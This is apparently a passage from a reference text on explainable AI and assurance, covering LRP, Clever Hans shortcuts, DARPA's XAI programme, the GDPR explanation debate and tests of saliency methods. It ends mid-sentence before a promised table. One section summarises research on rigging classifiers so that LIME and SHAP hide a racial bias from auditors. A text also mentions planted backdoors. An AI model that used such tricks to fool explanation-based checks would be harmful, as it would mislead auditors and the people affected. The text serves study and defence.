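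Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output score among the pixels of the input image. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes the method, which starts from the output and works backwards, layer by layer. Each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the output. Plotting each pixel's relevance as a colour produces a heatmap of the image.

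This rule does not fully determine the heatmap. Bach and colleagues gave an example of a division that keeps the total constant but counts every pixel as evidence for the answer, which is rarely realistic. They defined LRP as a set of constraints, and versions that satisfy them can give different results. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) tested the faithfulness of these heatmaps by randomly altering regions of an image, beginning with the most relevant. The classifier's score fell faster than when they altered regions in a random order. Other researchers devised further tests from 2018.

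### The horse classifier

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions and do arithmetic. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that careful examination showed he relied on subtle facial expressions of the people asking, and could not answer without seeing a face. His answers were often right, so checking more of them in the same way would not have revealed how he got them.

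In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) described image classifiers with the same problem. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns across an image. Both had learned to recognise 20 kinds of object, and they were tested on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The neural network was clearly better overall, but the two were almost level on horses, where average precision (how well a classifier ranks the right images first) was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

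LRP heatmaps showed that the neural network recognised horses mostly from the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner of the image, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small tag naming their source. Many of the other horse photographs came from riding competitions, and in those the Fisher vector classifier relied on hurdles and similar surroundings.

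To check this, the researchers edited some of the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier also called a sports car a horse after they added the tag to its picture. These edits are better evidence than the heatmap alone, because they test the model directly and do not depend on LRP being faithful. But without the heatmap, nobody would have had a reason to try them, as researchers had used the photographs for almost a decade without noticing the tag.

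The same group had first reported the tag in 2015 in *Analyzing Classifiers*, which also described a similar fault. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them. Lapuschkin and colleagues later tested it on a picture of a shipwreck on land, which it labelled as an aeroplane.

The tag was in the test photographs too. A shortcut that runs through all the data raises the training and test scores together, as *Current cancer driver variant predictors learn to recognize driver genes* explains for programs that look for the mutations behind cancer. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and then does badly on the test. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists similar shortcuts in fields from medical imaging to language models.

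An unexpected strategy isn't always clearly a fault. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a neural network that played a pinball video game at a superhuman level. Heatmaps showed that it ignored the flippers. It scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over a switch. On a real machine, such nudging would soon have ended the game, but the strategy is a good one for someone who wants only a high score in the video game.

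### Knowing that a reason is wrong

For assurance, these cases showed that an explanation can expose a shortcut that a test score hides, but only if someone can recognize that the model's reason is wrong. Anyone can tell that a source tag is irrelevant to whether an image shows a horse. Seeing the problem with the asthma rule takes some medical knowledge, and other patterns in the same pneumonia model were difficult even for specialists to judge.

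The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but said that this needed investigation. Predicted risk also jumped at the ages of 67 and 86. They thought the first jump might reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement. The second, they thought, might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it may be an artefact of the model. Because the graphs were the model itself, they showed exactly how it made predictions, but they did not settle which of these patterns were safe to rely on.

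People can also miss an error that an explanation shows. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object by hand and missed a fault in the neural network that had looked sound next to the horse classifier. They found it with SpRAy, a program that shrinks heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps marked the borders as relevant. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating the pixels at the edge, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane, and its output changed strongly when they padded the pictures in another way.

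None of these studies measured how often people miss such errors, a question that became more important from about 2020, when researchers began proposing the use of explanations in safety cases. Measuring this would require many models with known faults and a count of how many of the faults people found, but the husky experiment had one model with one rather obvious fault.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a larger experiment, in which they added ten artificial features that helped to predict the answer in the validation data but not in the final test data. They trained pairs of classifiers that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. Averaged over 800 runs, simulated users were good at identifying the better classifier of a pair from LIME's explanations. But the researchers had programmed these users to distrust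 every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation, whereas a real person would have had to work out which features to distrust.

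## How explainability and trustworthiness came to dominate assurance research, 2016 to 2021

Batarseh and colleagues sorted the papers in their survey of AI assurance by subject. By this report's count, they labelled none of the 20 papers from 2016 and 2017 as explainable AI, but 36 of the 63 from 2020. In the same period, the US military began funding research on explanations, legal scholars argued over whether a new European privacy law required them, and experts advising the European Commission included them in a list of requirements for trustworthy AI.

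### DARPA's XAI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. In August 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented possible applicants with DARPA's plans for a programme. The plans covered explainable models, the interface for showing explanations to users, and the psychology of explanation.

The programme started in May 2017 and was due to run for four years. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. This is more ambitious than LIME and heatmaps, which are only meant to explain a rationale. Knowing where a system is weak and what it will do next is close to what people want from assurance.

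The intended users were people who have to act on what an AI system produces. Gunning and Aha describe, for example, an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items to investigate, some of them false alarms. Another of their examples is an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on missions and must decide which tasks to give it next.

Eleven teams worked on methods for making AI explainable. Some modified neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise, or produced explanations along with their answers. Others trained models with a readable structure, or developed methods like LIME for explaining models that were already trained. A separate team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation satisfying and useful to people.

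Part of the case for the programme was a supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate it with a graph that ranks neural networks highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees the other way round. They call the graph notional, so it does not plot measurements. The pneumonia model from 2015 was both readable and accurate, so it does not fit the graph.

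Gunning and Aha argued that explanations must be judged by how much they help people, which requires experiments with users. In the planned experiments, people would do a task using an explainable system, the same system with partial or no explanations, or a standard system that could not produce explanations. The researchers would measure users' satisfaction, understanding of the system and task performance, and whether they trusted the system appropriately.

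These measures did not include faithfulness, and an unfaithful explanation can still satisfy people. The plan might catch some unfaithful explanations indirectly by having users predict what the system would do, since someone with a false idea of how a system works should tend to predict its behavior badly.

Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* presented DARPA's conclusions in July 2021, after user studies with about 12,700 participants. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. However, explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases.

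The result about wrong answers is the most encouraging for assurance because it suggests that explanations can help people catch errors, although Turek's summary does not include the size of the effect. The preference for explanations is much weaker evidence, since people may like explanations whether or not they are true.

One of the studies shows the difference between understanding a model and knowing whether it is right. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a model's diagnoses of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by showing radiologists a few well-chosen examples of what it had learned. Turek reports that the radiologists could then predict the model's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. The explanations worked and could help a radiologist anticipate the model's mistakes, but confirming a mistake still required finding out whether the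 patient had a collapsed lung.

Other results were more useful to developers. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a classifier to make it give wrong answers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors working alone. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used explanation methods to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and to correct its answer if not. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Because the benefit could be measured as accuracy, nobody had to judge whether the explanations were convincing.

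### The dispute over a right to explanation

The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, in April 2016. The law was to take effect in 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's global revenue, whichever was greater.

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) argued that the law would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions, such as which features matter most and whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely. They saw little hope of explaining the weights of a complex neural network. They presented the law as an opportunity for computer scientists to design better algorithms.

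Three parts of the GDPR matter here:

| Part | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Article 22 | A right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, but people then usually have the right to human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. |
| Articles 13 to 15 | A right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. |
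| Recital 71 | A statement that safeguards should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". |

Only the recital mentions an explanation of a decision. Recitals help governments and courts interpret a European law, but most lawyers do not regard them as binding.

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR gave people no right to have specific decisions explained. They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining one decision. A credit-scoring company can describe its system before scoring anyone, by saying what data it uses and what the score is for, but it can explain how a particular applicant's data produced her score only after scoring her. They concluded that the binding articles require only the general description, and called this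 a "right to be informed". An earlier draft of the law had included a right to have specific decisions explained, and they thought the legislators had left it out deliberately.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever people call it. They said the information should at least enable people to exercise their other rights. For example, the GDPR often lets people contest a decision, which is hard to do without knowing anything about the reasons for it.

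The disagreement was partly about what to call the right. The wording of the law did not settle the practical question of whether a rejected applicant could demand reasons for the decision in her own case.

### What a right to explanation would miss

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, doubted that such a right would help much even if people had it. Article 22 applies only to fully automated decisions, and few important decisions are fully automated. The GDPR also covers only personal data, which leaves out some of the systems that safety engineers worry about most. For example, it would not apply if a self-driving car killed a pedestrian because of a decision based entirely on traffic and road conditions.

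Edwards and Veale also argued that an explanation may not show that a system is biased, because some biases appear only when someone looks at all its users together. A simulation by Goodman and Flaxman shows such a bias. A lender estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and calculates a range of uncertainty around the estimate. It makes a loan only if the bottom of that range is above 90%. Everyone in the simulation has a 95% chance of repaying, regardless of race. But in samples of 500 people, the lender refuses the non-white applicants whenever they make up less than 30% of the population, because it has too little data on them to be confident.

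A refused applicant could receive a faithful explanation that the estimate was too uncertain. This would sound like ordinary caution, and the applicant would have no way of knowing that the lender had approved every white applicant with the same chance of repaying. Someone would have to compare the two groups to find out.

Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to explanation appears to solve a problem without changing anything. They wanted more attention to measures applied before a system makes decisions, such as impact assessments.

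European regulators also asked for more than explanations of individual decisions. Their guidelines on automated decisions included "algorithmic auditing", according to a table of EU duties in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022). This meant testing algorithms to prove that they perform as intended and do not produce discriminatory, erroneous or unjustified results.

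### Explanations that leave the model closed

The legal dispute also produced a new method. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) agreed that the GDPR contains no binding right to explanation, but proposed that companies could still tell people what would have had to be different for a decision to change. These explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

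In an invented example, a lender adds an applicant's annual income in thousands of euros to five times their years in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 30 + 10 = 40, so the lender refuses her. One counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan with an income of €40,000. Another is that she would have got it after four years in the job.

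The lender can check both statements by running the altered applications through the model. This is an advantage over LIME, whose simple model may imitate the real one badly. But an applicant told only about income will not learn that waiting two years would also work, and neither statement shows whether people who score 50 are more likely to repay than people who score 40.

### Seven requirements for trustworthy AI

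In 2018, a group of experts convened by the European Commission began work on ethical guidelines for AI. They published a draft that December and received more than 500 comments. The final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), appeared on 8 April. It describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements:

1. **Human agency and oversight.** People should be able to make informed decisions and oversee the system.
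2. **Technical robustness and safety.** The system should be secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. **Privacy and data governance.** Developers should protect personal data and ensure its quality.
4. **Transparency.** People should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and should get explanations suited to them.
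5. **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** The system should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to all.
6. **Societal and environmental well-being.** The system should benefit people, including future generations, and be environmentally friendly.
7. **Accountability.** Someone should be responsible for the system, auditors should be able to assess it, and people it harms should have redress.

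Explanations come under transparency and accuracy comes under robustness, so neither could make up for a lack of the other.

The group also wrote a list of questions to help organisations apply the requirements. After a trial that ended in December 2019, it published the final version in July 2020 as a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the group's 52 members, criticised the guidelines as soon as they came out. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also considered the guidelines deliberately vague, and told Times Higher Education that industry had dominated them and that their concrete recommendations had "no real normative substance". Even so, he thought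 they were the best in the world at the time.

The experts could easily have met the complaint about the word by calling their list "requirements for reliable AI" without changing its contents. Vagueness is a more serious problem for assurance, because an engineer cannot verify a system against a requirement that doesn't define failure. The guidelines call for accuracy but set no minimum score, and they call for explanations suited to the people concerned but give no way to judge whether they are suitable. A bank could turn the second requirement into a testable specification by requiring, for example, that nine out of ten refused applicants can correctly say what would have changed the decision, but it would have chosen that standard itself.

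Metzinger suspected a motive for the vagueness. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* describes what he called "ethics washing", in which companies join ethics debates to delay or prevent regulation. The same article says some members threatened to leave the group over a passage on long-term risks, and the passage was reduced to a hint in a footnote. A compromise among 52 people may well be vague even if nobody intends it, so the wording alone is not good evidence of a motive.

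A year later, in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed making such principles easier to check by having developers make verifiable claims. These are statements specific enough for evidence to count for or against them. "Our system treats applicants fairly" is too vague. An outsider with the records could test a more specific claim, such as this invented one: "Last year's approval rates for men and women with similar incomes differed by less than two percentage points."

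They recommended ten mechanisms for supporting such claims. Some were institutional, such as third-party audits, payments to people who discover biases or safety problems, and exercises in which experts try to make a system misbehave. Others concerned software and hardware, including records of how developers built a system and ways to measure the computing power they used. Interpretability was one of the ten, but most of the evidence would come from the other nine.

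These proposals address the charge of vagueness better than they address Metzinger's other worry, because a company can still choose to make only the claims it expects will pass.

### NIST's four principles

NIST described explainable AI as a key element of trustworthy AI and held a workshop on it in January 2021. In September, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out NIST's principles:

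- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** an explanation correctly reflects why the system produced an output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

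Phillips and colleagues wrote that laws, including the GDPR, and the wish for trustworthy AI had both motivated the search for ways to explain AI. This is direct evidence that the legal and ethical debates had influenced technical work, at least at one important agency.

Their third principle is what this reference calls faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues note that a system could satisfy the first two principles with understandable explanations that misdescribe how it works. They also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, as the constructed X-ray example did. In 2021, researchers had standard measures of decision accuracy but were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

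Accuracy can also conflict with being meaningful. A full account of a model may be useless to a patient, and a short one may omit details an engineer needs. Phillips and colleagues therefore allow the required level of detail to vary with the audience. This is sensible but makes the third principle harder to test, because a tester has to decide which omissions are acceptable.

Of the four principles, only the fourth directly limits when a system may give an answer. For example, if a user gives a bird-identification program a picture of an apple, the program should reply that it cannot find a bird. Following this principle could prevent some wrong answers even if nobody reads an explanation.

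### How the 2021 survey defined and scored assurance

Phillips and colleagues accepted that some AI systems may not need explanations. Batarseh and colleagues took a different view in a survey published the same year, which defined assurance as a process applied throughout an AI system's development that ensures its outcomes are "valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy and explainable to a layman", as well as ethical, unbiased and fair.

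Under this definition, a system that passes every test still lacks assurance if a layperson cannot understand an explanation of its outcomes. Because the definition makes explainability part of assurance, a paper on explanations can count as assurance research even if its methods do not help anyone find out whether a system is right.

Their definition of validation, by contrast, is narrower than the one used here. They adopted an older definition, in which validation means checking whether a system satisfies its specified requirements. The high-pitched smoke alarm would pass that check, although it fails to wake many children.

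Batarseh and colleagues looked for work published between 1985 and 2021. Their search terms were assurance, validation, verification and testing, and they included subareas of AI such as machine learning and expert systems. To find more papers, they also used areas such as data bias, fair AI, ethical AI and explainable AI. They identified more than 200 papers with relevant methods and scored each out of ten, with one point for every "yes" to these questions:

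1. Is the method specific to AI?
2. Does the paper describe a formal method?
3. Do the authors report successful results?
4. Does the method come with a large dataset for testing?
5. Could it work on large, real systems?
6. Do the authors say that they succeeded in assuring an AI system?
7. Is the method free of obvious limitations?
8. Does it generalise to other AI systems?
9. Have the authors applied it to a real problem?
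10. Do they compare it with other methods?

These scores include points for useful things, such as shared data and comparisons with other methods. But two of the ten points depend on authors declaring success, and authors who openly discuss their method's limitations might lose a point. Batarseh and colleagues also considered using citations, but found the citation data too incomplete and inconsistent.

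None of the questions covers whether an explanation is faithful. A method that gives convincing but false accounts of a model could score ten out of ten, so readers can't use the scores to decide which explanation methods to rely on as evidence.

### Counting the papers

The survey's main table has 244 entries, each with a year, a subarea and a score. The following totals are this reference's own count:

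| Period | Explainable AI | Expert systems | Machine, deep and reinforcement learning | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 0 | 27 | 1 | 9 | 37 |
| 2000–2015 | 1 | 13 | 14 | 24 | 52 |
| 2016–2021 | 65 | 0 | 64 | 26 | 155 |
| All years | 66 | 40 | 79 | 59 | 244 |

The column for expert systems uses the survey's broader label, knowledge-based systems, which make up nearly three quarters of entries before 2000 and none after 2015. Explainable AI accounts for 42% of entries from 2016 onwards, about as many as machine learning, deep learning and reinforcement learning combined.

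The change within the last period was quick:

| Year | Explainable AI | All entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 13 | 0% |
| 2017 | 0 | 7 | 0% |
| 2018 | 8 | 27 | 30% |
| 2019 | 21 | 44 | 48% |
| 2020 | 36 | 63 | 57% |

The shares matter more than the numbers because research on AI was growing rapidly anyway. DARPA's money and the European debates may have increased interest in explanations. The timing is consistent with this, as the first entries under this label after 2015 appear in 2018, the year after DARPA's programme began and the year the GDPR took effect. But it doesn't prove it, because LIME and SHAP came out in 2016 and 2017, and better methods could have produced a similar rise.

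### Does the claim of dominance hold up?

Batarseh and colleagues wrote that validation of data analytics and newer areas, such as explainable AI and trustworthy AI, had dominated assurance in recent years. Their table supports this for explainable AI, at least for 2019 and 2020, but the way they built the table makes explainable AI's lead look more certain than it is.

The biggest problem is that the search terms included explainable AI but did not name other approaches to assurance, such as monitoring a system while it runs or measuring its resistance to adversarial examples. Including those approaches would probably have turned up more papers on them and given explainable AI a smaller share. The size of this effect is unknown.

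The labels are also imprecise. The table lists AI Fairness 360, a set of tools for detecting and reducing bias, and a European Commission policy paper under explainable AI. The only entry with that label before 2016 is a 2007 paper about trustworthy intelligence in road vehicles. Some papers about explanations are under other headings. For example, Batarseh and colleagues labelled a 2018 survey called *Explainable artificial intelligence* as machine learning. Some of these errors raise the count for explainable AI and others lower it, and correcting them probably would not change the overall pattern.

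More surprisingly, the table leaves out the papers that introduced LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation, as well as the study of the pneumonia model. These papers helped make the later work possible, and all of them date from 2015 to 2017, when the table has no entries for explainable AI. The sudden rise in 2018 may therefore be partly due to the spread of the term "explainable AI", which DARPA had chosen for its programme, as well as to a change in what researchers were doing.

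Batarseh and colleagues also fitted trend lines to the number of papers in each subarea and predicted further growth. The line for explainable AI has a p-value of 0.44, which means that if there were no real trend, one at least that strong would appear by chance 44% of the time. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05, but the lowest among the survey's 11 lines is 0.15, for reinforcement learning.

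This is a good reason to ignore the forecast, but a weaker objection to the claim about the past, because a rise from none of 20 papers in 2016 and 2017 to 36 of 63 in 2020 is hard to dismiss as chance. Batarseh and colleagues did not explain in the paper how they fitted the lines, so it is unclear why such a steep rise gave such a high p-value.

The evidence that trustworthy AI dominated is much weaker. It was not among the listed search terms, and the table has no label for it. Papers with "trustworthy" in the title are labelled as explainable AI, machine learning or deep learning instead. Batarseh and colleagues wrote that explainable AI had been central, but that they had found few papers on fair, safe, transparent or trustworthy AI. Their sentence is awkwardly worded, but they appear to mean that these few papers lacked substantial formal methods.

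The European experts' list for trustworthy AI includes accuracy, robustness and safety, which engineers were testing long before anyone used the term. If the term means everything on that list, nearly all assurance research is about trustworthy AI. We can still say that it dominates in this sense, but we learn little from that about what researchers were working on.

The number of papers shows only how much attention a subject received. Entries on explainable AI averaged 5.0 out of ten, compared with 4.9 for all the others. These scores did not measure whether the explanations were faithful or helped anyone find errors. The table has only one entry from 2021 and three on natural language processing across all years, so it cannot show whether explainable AI kept its lead once large language models became widespread.

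## Tests of explanation methods, 2018 to today

The 2021 survey's scores did not measure faithfulness, although researchers had been testing it since at least 2015. In 2018, one group tried an especially simple test. They destroyed what a model had learned and checked whether the explanations changed.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image-classification networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A saliency map that explains how the trained network recognised a bird should change a great deal when the weights are randomised, because this destroys what the network learned.

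The plain gradient, the derivative used in the first saliency maps, passed this test. GradCAM, which computes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers, also passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the GradCAM map, failed too.

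The failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a model or training data. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so people who only looked at the maps could easily miss the fault.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images these networks did no better than guessing. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the answer.

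Some methods, including gradient × input, gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has a value of 0 and therefore a score of 0, whatever the weights are, so the shape of the digit appears even in the map of a random network. Scrambling the weights did disrupt the signs of the scores, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, but this is not visible in a map that shows only the size of each score.

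*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found a similar pattern in image models: every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to scrambling. Other researchers questioned the test itself. Adebayo and colleagues had compared maps partly with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is near 1 for images that look alike and near 0 for unrelated ones. One factor in its formula is

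(2σ_AB + *C*) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + *C*)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance (how far they vary together) and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero. If their variances are 1 and *C* is 0.01, the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. The test rewards low similarity, so meaningless noise gets an excellent score, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out.

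They also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same after scrambling. If a network's lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights in the layers above can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map will leave it blank both before and after. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation both do badly on the scrambling test. But when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of an image and measured the effect on the network's output, both methods predicted that effect much better than the plain gradient did.

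This argument applies to networks with only their upper layers scrambled, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation had changed little even when all the layers were scrambled. That result may depend on the images, because Guided Backpropagation passed the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

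Researchers still use the scrambling test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and took the low similarity after scrambling as a sign that the maps show what the model uses. Noise would also have produced a low similarity, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

### Explanations that hide a bias

LIME and SHAP query a model on altered copies of an input, many of which look unlike any real case. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They started with classifiers that discriminated completely, for example by labelling defendants high-risk solely because they were African American. They then built versions that treated real people the same way but relied on a harmless feature when an input looked artificial. The explanations from LIME and SHAP mostly reflected the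 harmless behaviour.

The table shows how often the explanation no longer ranked race or gender first, when the rigged classifier used a single harmless feature:

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities, by crime rate | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

The classifiers built to fool LIME gave the same answers as the biased originals for every real case in the test data. Those built to fool SHAP matched the originals in only 75% to 91% of cases, so hiding the bias from SHAP also changed some real decisions. A classifier rigged against LIME did not fool SHAP. The study did not cover saliency maps. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt at a defence against such classifiers.

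An auditor could have caught the most successful of these deceptions without using an explanation method, by comparing the model's real decisions for each group. In the test data, the classifier rigged against LIME labelled every African American defendant, and nobody else, high-risk. The danger is greatest when a regulator or customer examines a model that someone else wants to sell. Developers looking for faults in their own model have little reason to rig it.

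### Methods that disagree

Even without deliberate deception, two methods often explain the same output differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 usually applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

The researchers turned the interviewees' ideas of disagreement into measures. Feature agreement is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top *k*:

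feature agreement = |top *k* of A ∩ top *k* of B| / *k*

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists. Suppose one method ranks income, age and debt as its top three features, and another ranks income, debt and postcode. Feature agreement is 2/3 because both lists include income and debt, but rank agreement is 1/3 because only income is in the same position.

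Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked image patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

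Some of the higher figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. One of the datasets has only seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five must share at least three, so feature agreement could not have been lower than 0.6.

Two explanations can disagree even when both are faithful to the model. For a model that computes 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, the gradient is 3 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so *a* looks more important. Gradient × input gives 3 for *a* and 10 for *b*, so *b* looks more important. Both are accurate, but the gradient shows how the output would respond to a small change in each input, while gradient × input shows how much each input adds to the present total. Someone who reads either one simply as "importance" may draw the wrong conclusion.

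Practitioners seem to have no good way of choosing between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed such explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle the conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Such models might be easier to explain, but training a model to make two methods agree also makes their agreement weaker evidence that either is right.

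### Can explanations reveal a shortcut?

In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on similar data. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, and the 408 with it came from figures in scientific papers and from websites. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between these sources to predict whether an X-ray showed the disease.

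The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Saliency maps suggested a reason, as they sometimes highlighted the lungs but also often highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the markers that show the patient's left or right side.

To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the image without the disease by a factor of about a million. Only about four of 1,000 control swaps using random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The test used a single pair of images, but its result doesn't depend on the saliency map being faithful.

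The Spanish X-rays revealed the failure, and the explanations helped to find its cause. Testing on X-rays from a second hospital will not always expose a shortcut. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals, so if more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a shortcut and still score well on the external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics.

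They also had some idea of what to look for, because earlier research had found pneumonia models relying on text in X-rays. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the user does not know what the shortcut is. In X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background that always appeared with one answer. They counted a model as faulty if adding this shortcut to other images switched more than 85% of its answers to that one, and as normal if it switched less than 10%.

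Saliency maps usually highlighted a visible shortcut when the image contained it. Unfortunately, they often did so for normal models too. The next table uses the plain gradient, which had passed the scrambling test in 2018. It shows how closely the map for a tagged image resembled an ideal map marking only the tag, measured by SSIM:

| Task | Model relies on the tag | Model does not rely on the tag |
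|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For dogs, the map highlighted the tag slightly more when the model was not relying on it. An engineer could not have told from the map alone which model was faulty. The methods were worse still at detecting background blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

Someone unaware of a tag may also inspect only untagged images. On those images, the gradient maps of faulty and normal models differed, with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer usually has no normal model for comparison, and the difference would not reveal its cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

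Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The figures are median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

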